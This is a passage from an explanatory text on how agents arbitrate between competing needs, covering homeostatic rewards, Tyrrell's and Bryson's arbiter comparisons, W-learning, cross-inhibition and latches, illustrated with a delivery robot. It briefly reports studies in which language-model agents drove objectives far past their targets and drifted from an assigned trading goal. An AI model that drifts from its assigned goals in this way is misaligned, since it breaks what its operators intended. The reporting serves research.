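The starting value *D*₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by keeping its later deficits small. Deficits that come sooner count more than distant ones. An agent that learns to maximise this reward therefore learns to keep its body stable.

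The cancellation that closes the loophole also makes the method unsuitable for penalizing harm to other people. If *D* included a "danger" term that rose when the robot hit someone and fell again during an hour of careful driving, that hour would cancel most of the penalty. Careful driving doesn't undo an injury the way recharging restores a battery or work clears a backlog, so the penalty should remain.

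### Whether language models keep a balance

Instead of using these formulas, a designer might simply tell a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to keep several quantities at sensible levels. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could do this. Both are now several generations old. Each model ran ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run.

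In the simplest homeostasis task, each model had to keep one number near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step the model replied with an amount to add. It earned one point per unit added and lost nothing while the number stayed within 10 of the target. Outside that band it lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target, so it lost 110 points when the number was 11 too high. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

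With two such numbers, both models repeatedly drove one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both in range for about forty steps, then began adding to the second number whether or not it was low. By step 100, the first number was 5 above its target and the second was 227 above. In another run, it increased the amount it added almost every time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and finished 10,978 above the target. Throughout, it had access to the rules, the complete history and a separate score for each number.

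This task involved no real conflict. The model could add any amount to either number, so it never had to neglect one for the other. In these two runs the first number stayed in range, but the model stopped treating a sufficient amount as enough.

Another task did force a choice. The model could add at most ten units per step, divided between two running totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. One run was a clear case of lock-out. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By the task's formula, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points. They would have earned about 6.3 on the second total and reduced the imbalance penalty, which had reached 460 points a step.

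Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these runs to illustrate failures and give no failure rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that an explicit hint about balance notably improved performance on the task with the ten-unit limit, though some runs still failed, and that a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover.

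One of several causes they suggest is that developers may train models on scores that add objectives together. If two goals add the same amount per unit, a 5–5 split and a 10–0 split get the same linear score, and if one goal adds slightly more, putting everything into it scores highest. With a score that flattens out, such as the square root, the even split scores √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5 and the lopsided one √10 ≈ 3.2. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that it explains these failures. A general habit of maximising should also have shown up when there was only one number, but the models did well then.

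The better-supported explanation is that the models copied their own recent actions. In a task about harvesting a renewable stock, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation and was still doing so at step 100. By then the stock had reached its maximum of 20, and the model could have taken 5 units at every step without lowering it. The model was no longer adjusting its harvest to the stock. *BioBlue* favours this explanation in a later abstract, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several objectives.

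*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated stock-trading job drift from their assigned goal. Recent models generally resisted drift more than older ones, but many still drifted when their history contained behaviour that had already strayed from the goal. This fits the copying explanation, although keeping to one assigned goal is a different task from balancing two quantities.

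If a language model did the planning for the delivery robot, an evaluator could directly check whether it was copying from its history. Late in a long shift, she would record the robot's charge, the backlog and the street conditions, then ask the model for a decision from that state twice, once with the full history and once with none. If the present state is enough to decide well, the two answers should usually agree.

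### Danger at a price

An agent may trade all the demands discussed so far against each other, for example by accepting a little less charge to make a few more deliveries. Girard and colleagues tested what happens when danger goes on the same scale. They placed a simulated animal in a 10 by 6 metre arena with two sources of food and a dangerous area across the direct route to the nearer one. The animal already had a map. Without the danger, it always went to the nearer food.

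The animal's planning system calculated how strongly each direction led towards danger, multiplied this by a fear level and subtracted the result from the direction's score. Fear stayed at 0.2 throughout, and only the food store varied:

| Food store at the start | Runs to the near food, past the danger | Runs to the far food, by the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (moderately hungry) | 2 | 18 |
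| 0.1 (nearly starved) | 13 | 7 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. A simplified version of the sum explains it. Suppose the near food has a closeness of 0.6, the far food 0.3, and the dangerous area 1. Hunger is one minus the food store. At a hunger of 0.5, the near food scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.10 and the far food scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the animal takes the safe route to the far food. At a hunger of 0.9, the scores are 0.34 and 0.27, so it goes to the near food despite the danger. Its fear is the same in both cases, but the greater hunger now outweighs it.

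An animal can do best by taking a dangerous route to food only when it is nearly starved. If the dangerous route kills one animal in ten and half of nearly starved animals die on the longer route, taking the risk raises a nearly starved animal's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. A moderately hungry animal almost always survives the longer route, so it should avoid the risk. The experiment doesn't show that the simulated animal began taking the risk at the right level of hunger, because the simulation had no measure of injury and the dangerous area did the animal no damage.

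### Demands that should stay off the scale

The same policy is much harder to defend for the delivery robot. If its battery runs flat, somebody has to fetch it with a van, which is far less serious than starvation, and the danger falls on pedestrians instead of the robot.

Squared deficits make this worse. Suppose that hurrying through a crowd carries a fixed penalty of 20 and relieves one unit of deficit. At a deficit of *d*, that relief is worth 2*d* − 1, so the robot waits when the deficit is 10 and relief is worth 19, but goes when the deficit is 11 and relief is worth 21. A higher penalty only raises the deficit at which the robot goes. Capping the value of every need and setting the penalty above the cap works for a single decision, but a learned agent adds up rewards over a whole future, so the penalty would have to exceed the total reward the agent might collect in that future.

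Letting the robot trade pedestrians' safety against its other needs also makes their safety depend on how well it manages those needs. If it puts off charging all morning, it will reach the school gate with a strong need to charge and calculate that it has good reason to hurry. A battery gauge that reads too low would have the same effect.

Any robot that moves among people has some chance of hurting one, so a robot forbidden to take any risk could never leave its dock. A strict safety limit can still allow some risk. The designer might fix a maximum speed near people and a minimum distance from them, and let the robot trade battery charge against deliveries freely within those bounds. The designer then weighs usefulness against risk once, in advance, and the robot doesn't weigh them again whenever it is late. Designers can write such a limit into training with constrained objectives, which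 cap the total penalty for unsafe behavior, or lexicographic ones, which satisfy the first objective before considering the next.

The decision is harder when a robot carries urgent medicine, because delay could also injure someone, and a rule that ignores the patient isn't obviously safer. It may be right to compare one person's injury with another's, but the robot's battery charge and delivery bonus should not be part of that comparison.

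Staying close to trained behaviour should rank below the limit on harm, so that the robot can still swerve to miss a child, but it can reasonably outweigh a few minutes' delay. Charging ranks between the limit on harm and deliveries. The robot can put off charging to make deliveries until its battery falls to the minimum charge, but it should never pass closer to people in order to charge.

Girard and colleagues' simulated animal weighs the dangerous area against its other needs, but a separate reflex steers it away from walls and obstacles and overrides every other decision when it gets too close. A robot could use a similar reflex to protect pedestrians. Because the reflex acts only at short range, it wouldn't stop the robot from choosing the crowded street, so the limit has to apply to route planning as well.

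An evaluator can find out whether a robot trades safety against its other needs or treats it as a fixed limit by repeating the hunger experiment. She would keep the crowd the same, vary the charge and the backlog, and measure how close the robot passes to people and how fast. If the distance shrinks as the battery runs down, the robot is trading safety against its need to recharge, even if it was designed not to. She should include the most extreme needs the robot could meet in service, because a robot that gives safety a large but finite weight will act as if it had a fixed limit until another need outweighs it. She would also need many more than twenty runs per level, since a robot that breaks the limit in one run out of eight would still have about a 7 per cent chance of getting through twenty without a violation.

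## Letting one drive win or combining all their votes

Once each demand has a number, the arbiter has to use the numbers to choose an action. It can follow a fixed order of priority, act on whichever drive is strongest at the moment, or add up every drive's scores for each action and choose the action with the best total. Researchers have built arbiters of all these kinds, and Tyrrell tested several in the same simulated animal to see how well it survived and bred.

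### Fixed layers

The roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the *subsumption architecture* in 1986. Robots of the time usually passed all their sensor readings through one central model of the world and then a central planner before moving their wheels. Brooks built his robots in layers, each a complete path from sensors to movement. In his example, the lowest layer avoids objects, the next wanders about, and the layers above explore and build maps. All the layers run at once, each with its own copy of the sensor data it needs. A higher layer takes control by blocking a lower layer's output or by *subsuming* it (replacing it with another signal).

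Engineers can build and test the lowest layer alone, then add the next without redesigning what is already there. If the map-building layer fails, the robot still avoids the furniture.

However, the layers above can override the bottom layer. If a delivery layer could replace the output of the layer that stops for people, the robot might drive into someone's legs. It would be safer to make stopping a reflex that overrides every other layer.

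The order of the layers also stays the same as needs change. Some simple animals seem to manage with a fixed order. Tyrrell describes *Pleurobranchaea*, a sea slug with a fairly strict ranking of behaviours that doesn't depend on how hungry it is. A delivery robot could not. If charging always ranked above delivery, the robot would sit at the dock until it was fully charged, and if charging always ranked below, it would ignore the dock as long as it had parcels. The usual solution is a trigger, such as a minimum charge below which the charging layer becomes active. But then much of the arbitration depends on the trigger, and the order of the layers doesn't determine where the designer should set it. Tyrrell left subsumption out of his comparison for a similar reason. It provides ways for modules to interrupt one another, but engineers can use them to build almost any arbiter.

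### Winner-take-all

A *winner-take-all* arbiter calculates the strength of every drive and chooses the best action for the strongest one, ignoring the others. The idea goes back to drive theories such as that of the psychologist Clark Hull.

In the final version of Tyrrell's drive model, the strength of thirst was

0.95 × (deficit + deficit × water signal)

where the water signal measures how strongly the animal perceives or remembers water. At a deficit of 0.4, thirst has a strength of 0.38 with no water about and 0.76 with a water signal of 1. The formula could never give more than 0.95, whereas a hazard clearly perceived in the next square scored 0.98 and a predator close by scored 0.99, so thirst could not outweigh either. An earlier version used the deficit alone. That animal walked straight across good water unless thirst was already its strongest drive, and it dithered.

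This kind of arbiter is easy to inspect. If the robot turns towards the dock, an engineer can look up the strength of each drive at that moment and see why. But the losing drives have no influence on how the robot satisfies the winning one, even when they could have led to a better choice that satisfied it just as well.

### Food to the west, a hazard to the north

Tyrrell illustrates this with an animal that has food to its west and a hazard, such as a cliff, to its north. The hazard is urgent, so the drive to avoid it wins. If avoiding the cliff is all that matters, the best move is directly away from it, so the animal heads south and gets no closer to the food.

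In a voting arbiter, every drive scores every action, and a score can be negative. With some made-up scores, the vote might go like this:

| Move | Hunger | Hazard avoidance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The animal goes west, which satisfies both drives. Avoiding a hazard is a proscriptive demand, so it only has to rule out north. The winner-take-all arbiter made the mistake of treating "not north" as "south".

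Now suppose the food is to the north-west. Hunger gives north-west 0.6 and west 0.4, while hazard avoidance gives north-west −0.5 and west 0. The totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the animal again goes west, although hunger alone would have sent it north-west and a drive to get away from the cliff would have sent it south. Going west is a *compromise action*, which has the highest combined score even though no single drive ranks it first.

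Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton proposed this kind of arbiter for robots in 1989. In their hierarchy, general aims, such as getting food, pass positive or negative preferences down to more specific ones, such as approaching visible food, and finally to single movements. No option is eliminated until the last step, when a single movement is chosen. Tyrrell calls this a *free-flow hierarchy* and compares it to a prime minister who hears every department's opinion of every policy before deciding. In a strict hierarchy, the prime minister would first decide which department mattered most, then adopt the policy that department preferred.

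Rosenblatt later developed the idea into the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, or DAMN, for self-driving vehicles. Each module votes for or against a range of steering commands. The arbiter multiplies each module's votes by that module's weight, adds them up and picks the command with the highest total.

Voting can avoid collisions that averaging would cause. If one module's command steers the vehicle left of a lamp post and another's steers it right, the average of the two steers it into the post. In a vote, both modules can give "straight ahead" a low score, so the vehicle goes round one side or the other.

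But enough positive votes can outweigh a negative one, just as hunger outweighed fear in Girard and colleagues' simulated animal. If a demand should never be outvoted, a designer can remove the actions it forbids before the vote.

### Tyrrell's comparison

Tyrrell tested these ideas on a small simulated animal that had to eat three kinds of food, drink, keep clean, stay at a suitable temperature, and avoid cliffs and two kinds of predator. It also had to find its way back to its den before dark. Its senses were unreliable, and it sometimes perceived predators that weren't there. Its score was the number of times it mated before it died.

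The first voting version scored zero because movements won every vote, so the animal walked until it died. Many drives voted for movements, since approaching food, fleeing and exploring all involve moving in some direction, while few voted for eating or mating.

Tyrrell first tried to fix this by reducing the votes for actions whose benefit was distant or uncertain. An animal benefits from eating immediately, but a walk towards remembered water takes time and a predator may interrupt it. The reductions were too large at first, so an animal close to starvation would not walk to food it could clearly see. He then made them smaller and changed how votes were added.

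Simply adding up the votes has two faults. Hunger can vote for west three times, because the animal sees food there, remembers food there and finds west worth exploring, even though one meal will satisfy it. Adding votes from different drives can also overstate the value of a direction. If a mate, water and shade all lie to the north-east, the animal may well be interrupted before it has courted and drunk, or the day may cool by then and make the shade unnecessary, so one walk is worth less than the sum of three separate ones. Tyrrell's new rule was a compromise between the sum of the votes and the largest single vote. For example, three votes of 0.4 beat a single vote of 1 if they are added, but lose if only the largest vote counts. He describes the rule as "something of a fudge".

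He ran each arbiter about 6,600 times, split between the standard world and three altered ones. These are the average numbers of matings, with "extended voting" as the final voting version:

| Arbiter | Standard | Altered senses | Altered navigation | Altered movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended voting | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
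| Strict hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The two lowest scores have fairly clear causes. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz pictured motivation as water collecting in a reservoir until it is released as behaviour. In Tyrrell's version, a food deficit controlled how fast the reservoir filled. The level therefore depended on the animal's past as well as current hunger, so two equally hungry animals could have very different urges to eat.

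The computer scientist Pattie Maes designed a network in which possible actions activate one another until one is strong enough to carry out. Hunger activated "approach food" only through "eat", and when the animal could not yet eat, the two actions kept strengthening each other. As a result, the animal often walked towards water when it could have eaten the food in front of it. These animals mated an average of 0.25 times, so at least three quarters of them died without mating.

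The comparison between voting and the strict hierarchy is more informative about combining demands. Tyrrell gave the strict hierarchy largely the same connections and weights, but removed negative votes and counted only the largest positive vote for each action. The strict hierarchy averaged 2.2 fewer matings than voting. Combining votes helped this animal, but how much depended heavily on the world. Nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the world with altered movement, and in the world with altered senses the gap is only 0.13, which could be chance.

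Tyrrell warns against reading much into small differences. He tuned every arbiter by hand and made some arbitrary choices, so the 0.12 difference between drives and the strict hierarchy means little. He puts more trust in faults he could trace to a cause, such as a reservoir that drifts away from the animal's present need.

### A simpler hierarchy

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson (2000) challenged the idea that a good arbiter has to weigh everything at once. She used Tyrrell's simulation and his code for the voting animal, and wrote a competing agent that attended to one thing at a time.

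Her animal had a list of activities in order of priority, each with a condition that triggered it. At every step, it did the highest activity whose condition held. Fleeing came first, then mating, returning home late in the day, looking around for predators, eating and drinking, and sleeping. Each activity had its own short list of actions. When mating, for example, the animal mated with a courted female if one was beside it, otherwise courted a receptive one beside it, and otherwise went towards one. After looking around for predators, the animal could not do so again for at least five steps, which let it do the activities lower on the list.

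Bryson began with only the mating list. That animal lived less than half a day on average but mated slightly more than twice, which was already far better than Maes's network. She then added the other activities and watched for mistakes. The animal froze in front of cats, which killed it, so she stopped it from freezing when it perceived one. It also wandered too far to find its den by nightfall, so she made it head for home whenever it started to get lost. Finally, she tried random settings for six thresholds, such as how sure the animal had to be of a predator before it fled, and kept the best settings.

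She also ran both animals in versions of the four worlds with much less food:

| World | Bryson's list | Extended voting | Bryson's list, scarce food | Extended voting, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered senses | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Altered navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, her animal clearly won in three worlds and clearly lost in the fourth. It averaged about 8.5 overall against 8.3, a difference small enough to be chance. When food was scarce, it won by a wide margin overall but still lost in the world with altered movement.

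Bryson acknowledges that it helped to have a score to beat. Her search through the thresholds took 4,400 runs, whereas Tyrrell had set his weights by hand, so some of her lead may come from better tuning. But her design was also much easier to tune. It had 26 thresholds, all but six set to one of four standard values, while the voting animal had 264 weights. Having fewer settings may matter more than the scores to an engineer who has to find out why a robot did something odd.

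Losing drives still had some influence on her animal's behavior. The animal kept falling off cliffs while chasing mates, so she made its choice of direction take cliffs into account. In Tyrrell's example, it could therefore head west for the food, because the winning activity can still choose a route that avoids the hazard. This suggests a compromise for the delivery robot, in which a short list decides whether to deliver or charge, and the winning activity has to steer around people.

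### When compromise pays

Neither contest isolates the value of compromise, since the animals differed in many other ways. Frederick Crabbe measured it more directly in a paper in *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, a collection edited by Bryson, Prescott and Seth (2005). He simplified the problem to one target and one danger in an open space, and calculated very nearly optimal behaviour as a standard for comparison.

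The target was worth 100 and an attack cost 100. At each step the target might disappear, as a potential mate might stop calling, and the danger might go away. In most versions the danger could strike only within 20 units, usually with a higher probability the closer the agent came. Crabbe compared the best behaviour with three simple rules:

- *Direct* goes straight to the target and ignores the danger.
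- *Max goal* goes straight to the target until it enters the danger zone, then straight away from the danger until it is out again.
- *Skirt* goes straight to the target but follows the edge of the danger zone instead of entering it.

The direct rule earned less than half as much as the other two. Max goal, a winner-take-all arbiter, zigzagged along the edge of the zone as control switched between the two goals. The best behaviour beat max goal by 29.6 per cent on average, and by 64.9 per cent from starting points on the far side of the danger. But it beat the skirt rule by only 0.1 per cent.

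Almost all the benefit therefore came from no longer zigzagging. An agent could get the same benefit by pursuing one goal and treating the danger zone as out of bounds, without weighing the target against the danger at every step. The best behaviour also involved less compromise than Crabbe had expected. Inside the danger zone, the best move was usually to run straight out and ignore the target. Compromise was more common outside the zone, where an agent on the far side of the danger turned early to take a shorter way round.

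This is a good argument for making the robot keep a fixed distance from people, since the rule has little downside and is much easier to check than a set of weights. But the experiment is far simpler than a pavement, because the agent knew exactly where the danger was and always had room to go round it. In front of a school, the zones around thirty children would merge, and a robot with only the skirt rule might circle the crowd for a long time when it should wait or take another street.

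Crabbe had earlier studied agents with two attractive targets, either of which might disappear. A cat stalking two birds, for example, might head between them to keep a chance at one if the other flies off. Here too, the best compromise did only slightly better than the best rule that pursued one target at a time.

Crabbe suggests that compromise matters more in choosing a destination than in choosing the next step. Suppose an animal needs food and water. Good food is in one place and good water in another, each worth 10, but travelling to both subtracts 14. A third place has poorer food and water, worth 6 each, and travelling there subtracts only 3. The trip to both good places is worth 20 − 14 = 6, and the trip to the poorer place is worth 12 − 3 = 9. An arbiter that let hunger or thirst choose alone would never pick the third place, because it is not the best option for either drive alone.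 Averaging the directions to the good food and the good water could send the animal somewhere with neither.

Crabbe had not yet tested this hypothesis. If it is right, the delivery robot should weigh its needs together when it plans the next hour, for instance by choosing a customer near the dock. Once it sets off, it can concentrate on that trip and keep its distance from people.

### Letting the module with most to lose decide

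Tyrrell and Bryson set their numbers largely by trial and error. If each drive is a separate module that learns from its own rewards, the numbers can be learned instead. Most such modules estimate the long-run value of each action for their own goal. Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, points out that these estimates show how strongly a module prefers an action as well as which action it prefers, and so where it could compromise with little loss.

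Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed a way to use this. Each module suggests its favourite action, and the robot obeys the module that would lose most if it were overruled. Suppose that the charging and delivery modules value two actions like this:

| Action | Charging module | Delivery module |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the dock | 10 | 11 |
| Deliver across town | 4 | 12 |

The delivery module has the highest single value, 12, and would win if the robot chose the action with the highest value. But the delivery module loses only 1 if the robot goes to the dock, while the charging module loses 6 if the robot crosses town. W-learning compares these losses, so the robot goes to the dock.

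If the modules have different sets of actions, they can't look up one another's actions in a table like this. Instead, a module learns from experience what happens when the robot doesn't obey it. Each time, it records

loss = value expected from its own action − (reward received + γ × value of the new situation)

where γ discounts the future, as before. The average of these losses in a given situation is the module's *W-value*, and the highest W-value wins. A missed reward counts in the same way as a punishment, so the method does more than avoid disasters.

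Adding up every module's losses instead can sacrifice one module to several others. Suppose three modules would each lose 3 if the robot went to the dock, and the charging module would lose 8 if it didn't. The total is 9 against 8, so the robot stays out. Under W-learning, it goes to the dock because the charging module has the largest single loss. Humphrys argues that collective methods are also prone to dithering, because they keep interrupting plans in favor of the majority. W-learning usually leaves one module in control until another loses too much from its choices.

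W-learning can miss a good compromise, however, because it considers only each module's highest-valued action. If the robot could deliver a parcel on its way to the dock, and this was worth 9.5 to the charging module and 11.5 to the delivery module, neither would lose more than 0.5, but W-learning would not consider the action because it is neither module's top choice. Finding such an action requires a shared list of actions that every module can score.

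The evidence for W-learning is mixed. Humphrys expected that minimising the worst loss would generally beat both collective methods and following the module with the highest value. But in his simulated house, a fully decentralised version, in which each module sensed only part of the situation, did worse than following the highest value. The modules could not judge their losses accurately from what they sensed. He suggests the decentralised version might have compared better in a world where seizing sudden opportunities mattered more.

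Humphrys calls this method "fair", but like squared deficits, its results depend on the units. If engineers multiplied all the delivery module's rewards by ten, it would win far more often. A module for protecting pedestrians could lose because its rewards were on a smaller scale, so W-learning is better suited to choosing between deliveries and charging than to enforcing a limit on harm.

Dividing an agent into modules may also help it learn. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg, Dubey, Berwian and Cohen, 2023) compared agents made of several learners, one for each need, with agents that learned from a single combined score. The agents with several learners explored more without added randomness and coped better when their surroundings changed. This may be because when one need becomes urgent, its learner takes the agent to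 places where the other learners would not have taken it.

Separate learners can still misjudge their losses, because the formula above values the new situation as if the module will control the robot from then on. Suppose charging is worth 10 to the charging module, γ is 0.9, and one more delivery delays the trip to the dock by only one step. The charging module then records a loss of 10 − 9 = 1. If the delivery module would lose 2 by waiting, it wins, and the same thing happens at the next step. After twenty deliveries in a row, the charging module has lost 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8, but it never recorded a loss of more than 1. The recorded loss jumps only when one more delivery would put the dock out of reach, and by then the robot has no spare charge for a detour. One remedy is to train each module on what the robot actually does, so that its estimates include the times when other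 modules take control.

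## Setting how long an activity persists

When an arbiter compares needs afresh at every step, a charging module can lose narrowly twenty times in a row. More often, the arbiter switches between activities too often. A designer can correct this by making the current activity harder to displace, but then has to decide how much harder, and which interruptions to allow regardless.

### Half an hour between food and water

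Suppose an animal is 10.1 units short of water and 10 units short of food. It starts at the water, and the food is a five-minute walk away. Each minute of drinking or eating reduces the corresponding deficit by one unit, and neither deficit grows over time. Once a minute, the animal compares the two deficits and goes to reduce the larger one.

It drinks for one minute, which brings its thirst down to 9.1. Hunger is now larger, so it walks for five minutes and eats for one, which brings hunger down to 9. Thirst is now larger by 0.1, so it walks back. After half an hour it has drunk three times and eaten twice. It has relieved 5 units and spent 25 minutes walking.

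A second animal switches only when the other deficit is at least 4 units larger. It drinks for five minutes, and by then its thirst is 5.1 and its hunger is still 10. Then it walks to the food, eats for nine minutes until its hunger is 1, walks back and drinks until it is no longer thirsty. In the same half hour, it relieves 19.1 units of deficit and walks for ten minutes.

But it is still 1 unit short of food, and under the rule it can't leave the water until the gap reaches 4. This is a mild lock-out. A real animal's hunger would eventually grow to 4, but until then the animal would stand beside the water with nothing to do.

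A third animal drinks its fill before it eats, and relieves all 20.1 units in 26 minutes. That looks like the best policy, but only if nothing interrupts it. The table scores all three by adding the squares of the remaining deficits, so a lower penalty is better:

| Rule | Units relieved in 30 minutes | Penalty after 15 minutes | Penalty after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the larger deficit | 5 | 147 | 114 |
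| Switch at a gap of 4 | 19.1 | 51 | 1 |
| Finish one, then start the other | 20.1 | 100 | 0 |

If a predator drives the animals off after fifteen minutes, the second animal is much better off than the third. If the predator had come after ten minutes, the second would have been slightly worse off, because it would have spent half its time walking. The right amount of persistence therefore depends on both the length of the walk and when interruptions are likely.

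### Strengthening the current activity or weakening its rivals

A fixed gap is the crudest kind of persistence. In Houston and Sumida's model, an activity strengthens itself by positive feedback. The urge to drink is the water deficit plus a boost. Each unit drunk adds to the boost, which also fades at a steady rate, so during a long drink it levels off at

boost per unit × units drunk per minute ÷ rate of fading

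With a boost of 2 per unit, one unit a minute and a fading rate of 0.5 a minute, the boost levels off at 4. This works much like the fixed gap, except that the boost takes a few minutes to build up. It also lets the animal act on its last unit of hunger. Once the animal's thirst is zero it stops drinking, the boost fades, and within about three minutes the remaining hunger is the stronger urge.

The boost has to fade, because otherwise every sip would add to it permanently, which Marshall and colleagues describe as runaway positive feedback.

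In Ludlow's model, the current activity inhibits all the others but isn't itself strengthened. When another need becomes strong enough to overcome the inhibition, the animal switches, and the new activity inhibits the rest. If the inhibition is 1.5 times the strength of the current activity, an animal drinking with a thirst of 6 won't switch to eating until its hunger reaches 9. Once its thirst has fallen to 0.6, a hunger of 0.9 is enough. The gap required for switching therefore shrinks as the animal meets its need, whereas a fixed gap of 4 is trivial for an animal that is 50 units short and enormous for one that is 1 unit short. The drawback is that an animal with two small needs may walk for five minutes to relieve half a unit.

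### Inhibition in both directions

Marshall and colleagues started from Houston and Sumida's model and added *cross-inhibition*, in which each motivation lowers the other in proportion to its own strength. In Ludlow's model only the current activity inhibits, but here both do, all the time. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the motivation levels for drinking and eating, and *x*₁ is the water deficit, their equation for drinking amounts to

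rate of change of *v*₁ = *c* × (rate of change of *x*₁) + *k* × (*x*₁ − *v*₁) − *w* × *v*₂

The equation for eating is the same with the subscripts exchanged, and the animal acts on the greater motivation.

The first term determines how much motivation changes when the deficit changes. As the animal drinks, *x*₁ falls. If *c* is 1, motivation falls by the same amount. If *c* is between 0 and 1, motivation falls by less, and if *c* is negative, drinking makes the animal more motivated to drink. This is another form of Houston and Sumida's boost.

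The second term pulls motivation towards the deficit. The constant *k* is the decay rate, which sets how quickly a motivation that has risen above its deficit falls back towards it.

The last term is cross-inhibition, with strength *w*. If *w* is zero, the model is Houston and Sumida's. If *k* is also zero and *c* is 1, motivation follows the deficit, and the animal behaves like the first animal in the example.

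What matters most is whether *w* is larger than *k*. If the two deficits are equal and steady, subtracting one equation from the other gives

rate of change of (*v*₁ − *v*₂) = (*w* − *k*) × (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

so when inhibition exceeds decay, a small lead grows by itself, and when decay exceeds inhibition, the lead shrinks. Take two deficits of 10 and a decay of 2. With an inhibition of 3, one motivation rises to 10 and the other falls to zero. With an inhibition of 1, both settle at about 6.7, where a few sips are enough to reverse their order.

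With an inhibition of 3, hunger can't begin to recover until *k* times the food deficit exceeds *w* times the motivation to drink. That happens roughly when thirst has fallen to two thirds of hunger. The ratio of *w* to *k*, here 1.5, therefore has the same effect as the multiplier of 1.5 in the example of Ludlow's model.

To find good settings, the team simulated an animal walking between food and water, stopped it at random moments and scored its remaining deficits. They repeated this with travel times and interruption rates that each varied tenfold. In every combination, the best setting had cross-inhibition that was stronger than the decay.

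The exact best setting varied unpredictably from one combination to the next. But every setting with some positive feedback, some decay and an inhibition greater than the decay came within 3 per cent of the best one found, while the best and worst settings tested differed by over 12 per cent on average. A designer who doesn't know how long a robot's journeys will be can therefore get most of the benefit by meeting these conditions.

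The benefit is fairly modest, and the simulation favored persistent animals because deficits did not grow while the animal neglected them. Persistence could hurt the animal only if it was interrupted. A delivery robot's battery drains while it works, so an inhibition far above the decay could leave it stranded. "Best" means the best version of this one mechanism, and Marshall and colleagues leave open whether some other rule would do better.

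A different setting suits a single decision based on noisy evidence, such as whether a shape ahead is a person or a signpost. Accuracy in such decisions is highest when inhibition equals decay. An early lead then neither grows nor fades, so early and late evidence count equally. A robot that used its task-switching settings to identify what it saw would tend to stick with its first impression.

### Fatigue and time-sharing

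In the models so far, a steady need that is much larger than the others keeps control until the animal has reduced it. In the 1990s, Bruce Blumberg, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, wanted his simulated animals to take breaks, so he combined Ludlow's inhibition with a kind of fatigue. Each activity has a level of interest that falls while the activity runs and recovers while it is inactive, and the arbiter multiplies the activity's strength by this level.

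Suppose that delivering parcels has a strength of 8 and cleaning the camera lens a strength of 3. Interest in deliveries starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a minute. Ignoring inhibition, the strength of deliveries drops to 8 × 0.36 = 2.88 after 32 minutes, and the robot stops to clean its lens. Interest in deliveries recovers during the break, and the robot goes back to them. This is time-sharing, because delivering parcels was the more pressing need throughout. If the lens had been clean, cleaning would have had a strength of zero and the robot would have kept delivering.

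Fatigue also limits the damage from a faulty input, such as the artificial hunger in Burnett and colleagues' mice. An activity whose input is stuck on high would still give way to others now and then, although it would keep coming back.

Fatigue does harm when activities are far apart and when it applies to safety. If switching activities takes a four-minute drive each way, regular breaks make the robot dither. If avoiding people were one of the activities, and its level of interest fell by 0.02 a minute, the robot would be least careful after a long stretch in a crowd.

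### Slow states and latches

Bryson (2008), in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, looks to body chemistry to explain persistence. Nerve cells fire for only milliseconds, which suits the details of a movement, while learning lasts for months or years. Hormones and similar chemicals act over minutes or longer, about as long as a meal or a fight. They are the oldest form of action selection, older than nerve cells. She argues that they survive in animals with large brains because they prevent dithering between major goals.

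She distinguishes two kinds of slow state by how they change over time. A drive such as hunger builds up gradually, and eating brings it down fairly fast. An emotion such as anger rises quickly after some event and then fades gradually. She thinks one program could represent both, with the directions reversed.

Her program for a drive contains a *latch*, made of two thresholds and one bit of memory. The drive becomes active when it rises above the upper threshold and inactive when it falls below the lower one. Between the thresholds it stays as it was, and the bit records whether it is active. A robot might start charging when its battery falls to 25 per cent and stop at 80 per cent. At 50 per cent it could be charging or not, depending on which threshold it crossed last. With a single threshold at 25 per cent, it would charge to 26, leave, and return to the dock within minutes.

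The lower charge limit has to leave enough charge for the robot to finish the longest activity it is allowed to complete and then reach the dock. If the battery loses half a percentage point a minute, a delivery can take twenty minutes and the drive to the dock takes four, a robot that starts a delivery just above 25 per cent can reach the dock with about 13 per cent left. With a limit of 10 per cent, it could run out of charge before reaching the dock.

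Bryson used latches to make simulated monkeys alternate between grooming each other and wandering. The latches worked until something outside the monkey interrupted it. If a grooming partner walked off when the monkey was almost satisfied, the latch was still set, and the monkey might spend five minutes finding a new partner only to lose interest after five seconds of grooming. She compares this to a person who runs out of boiled eggs when nearly full, and asks whether anyone would start boiling more.

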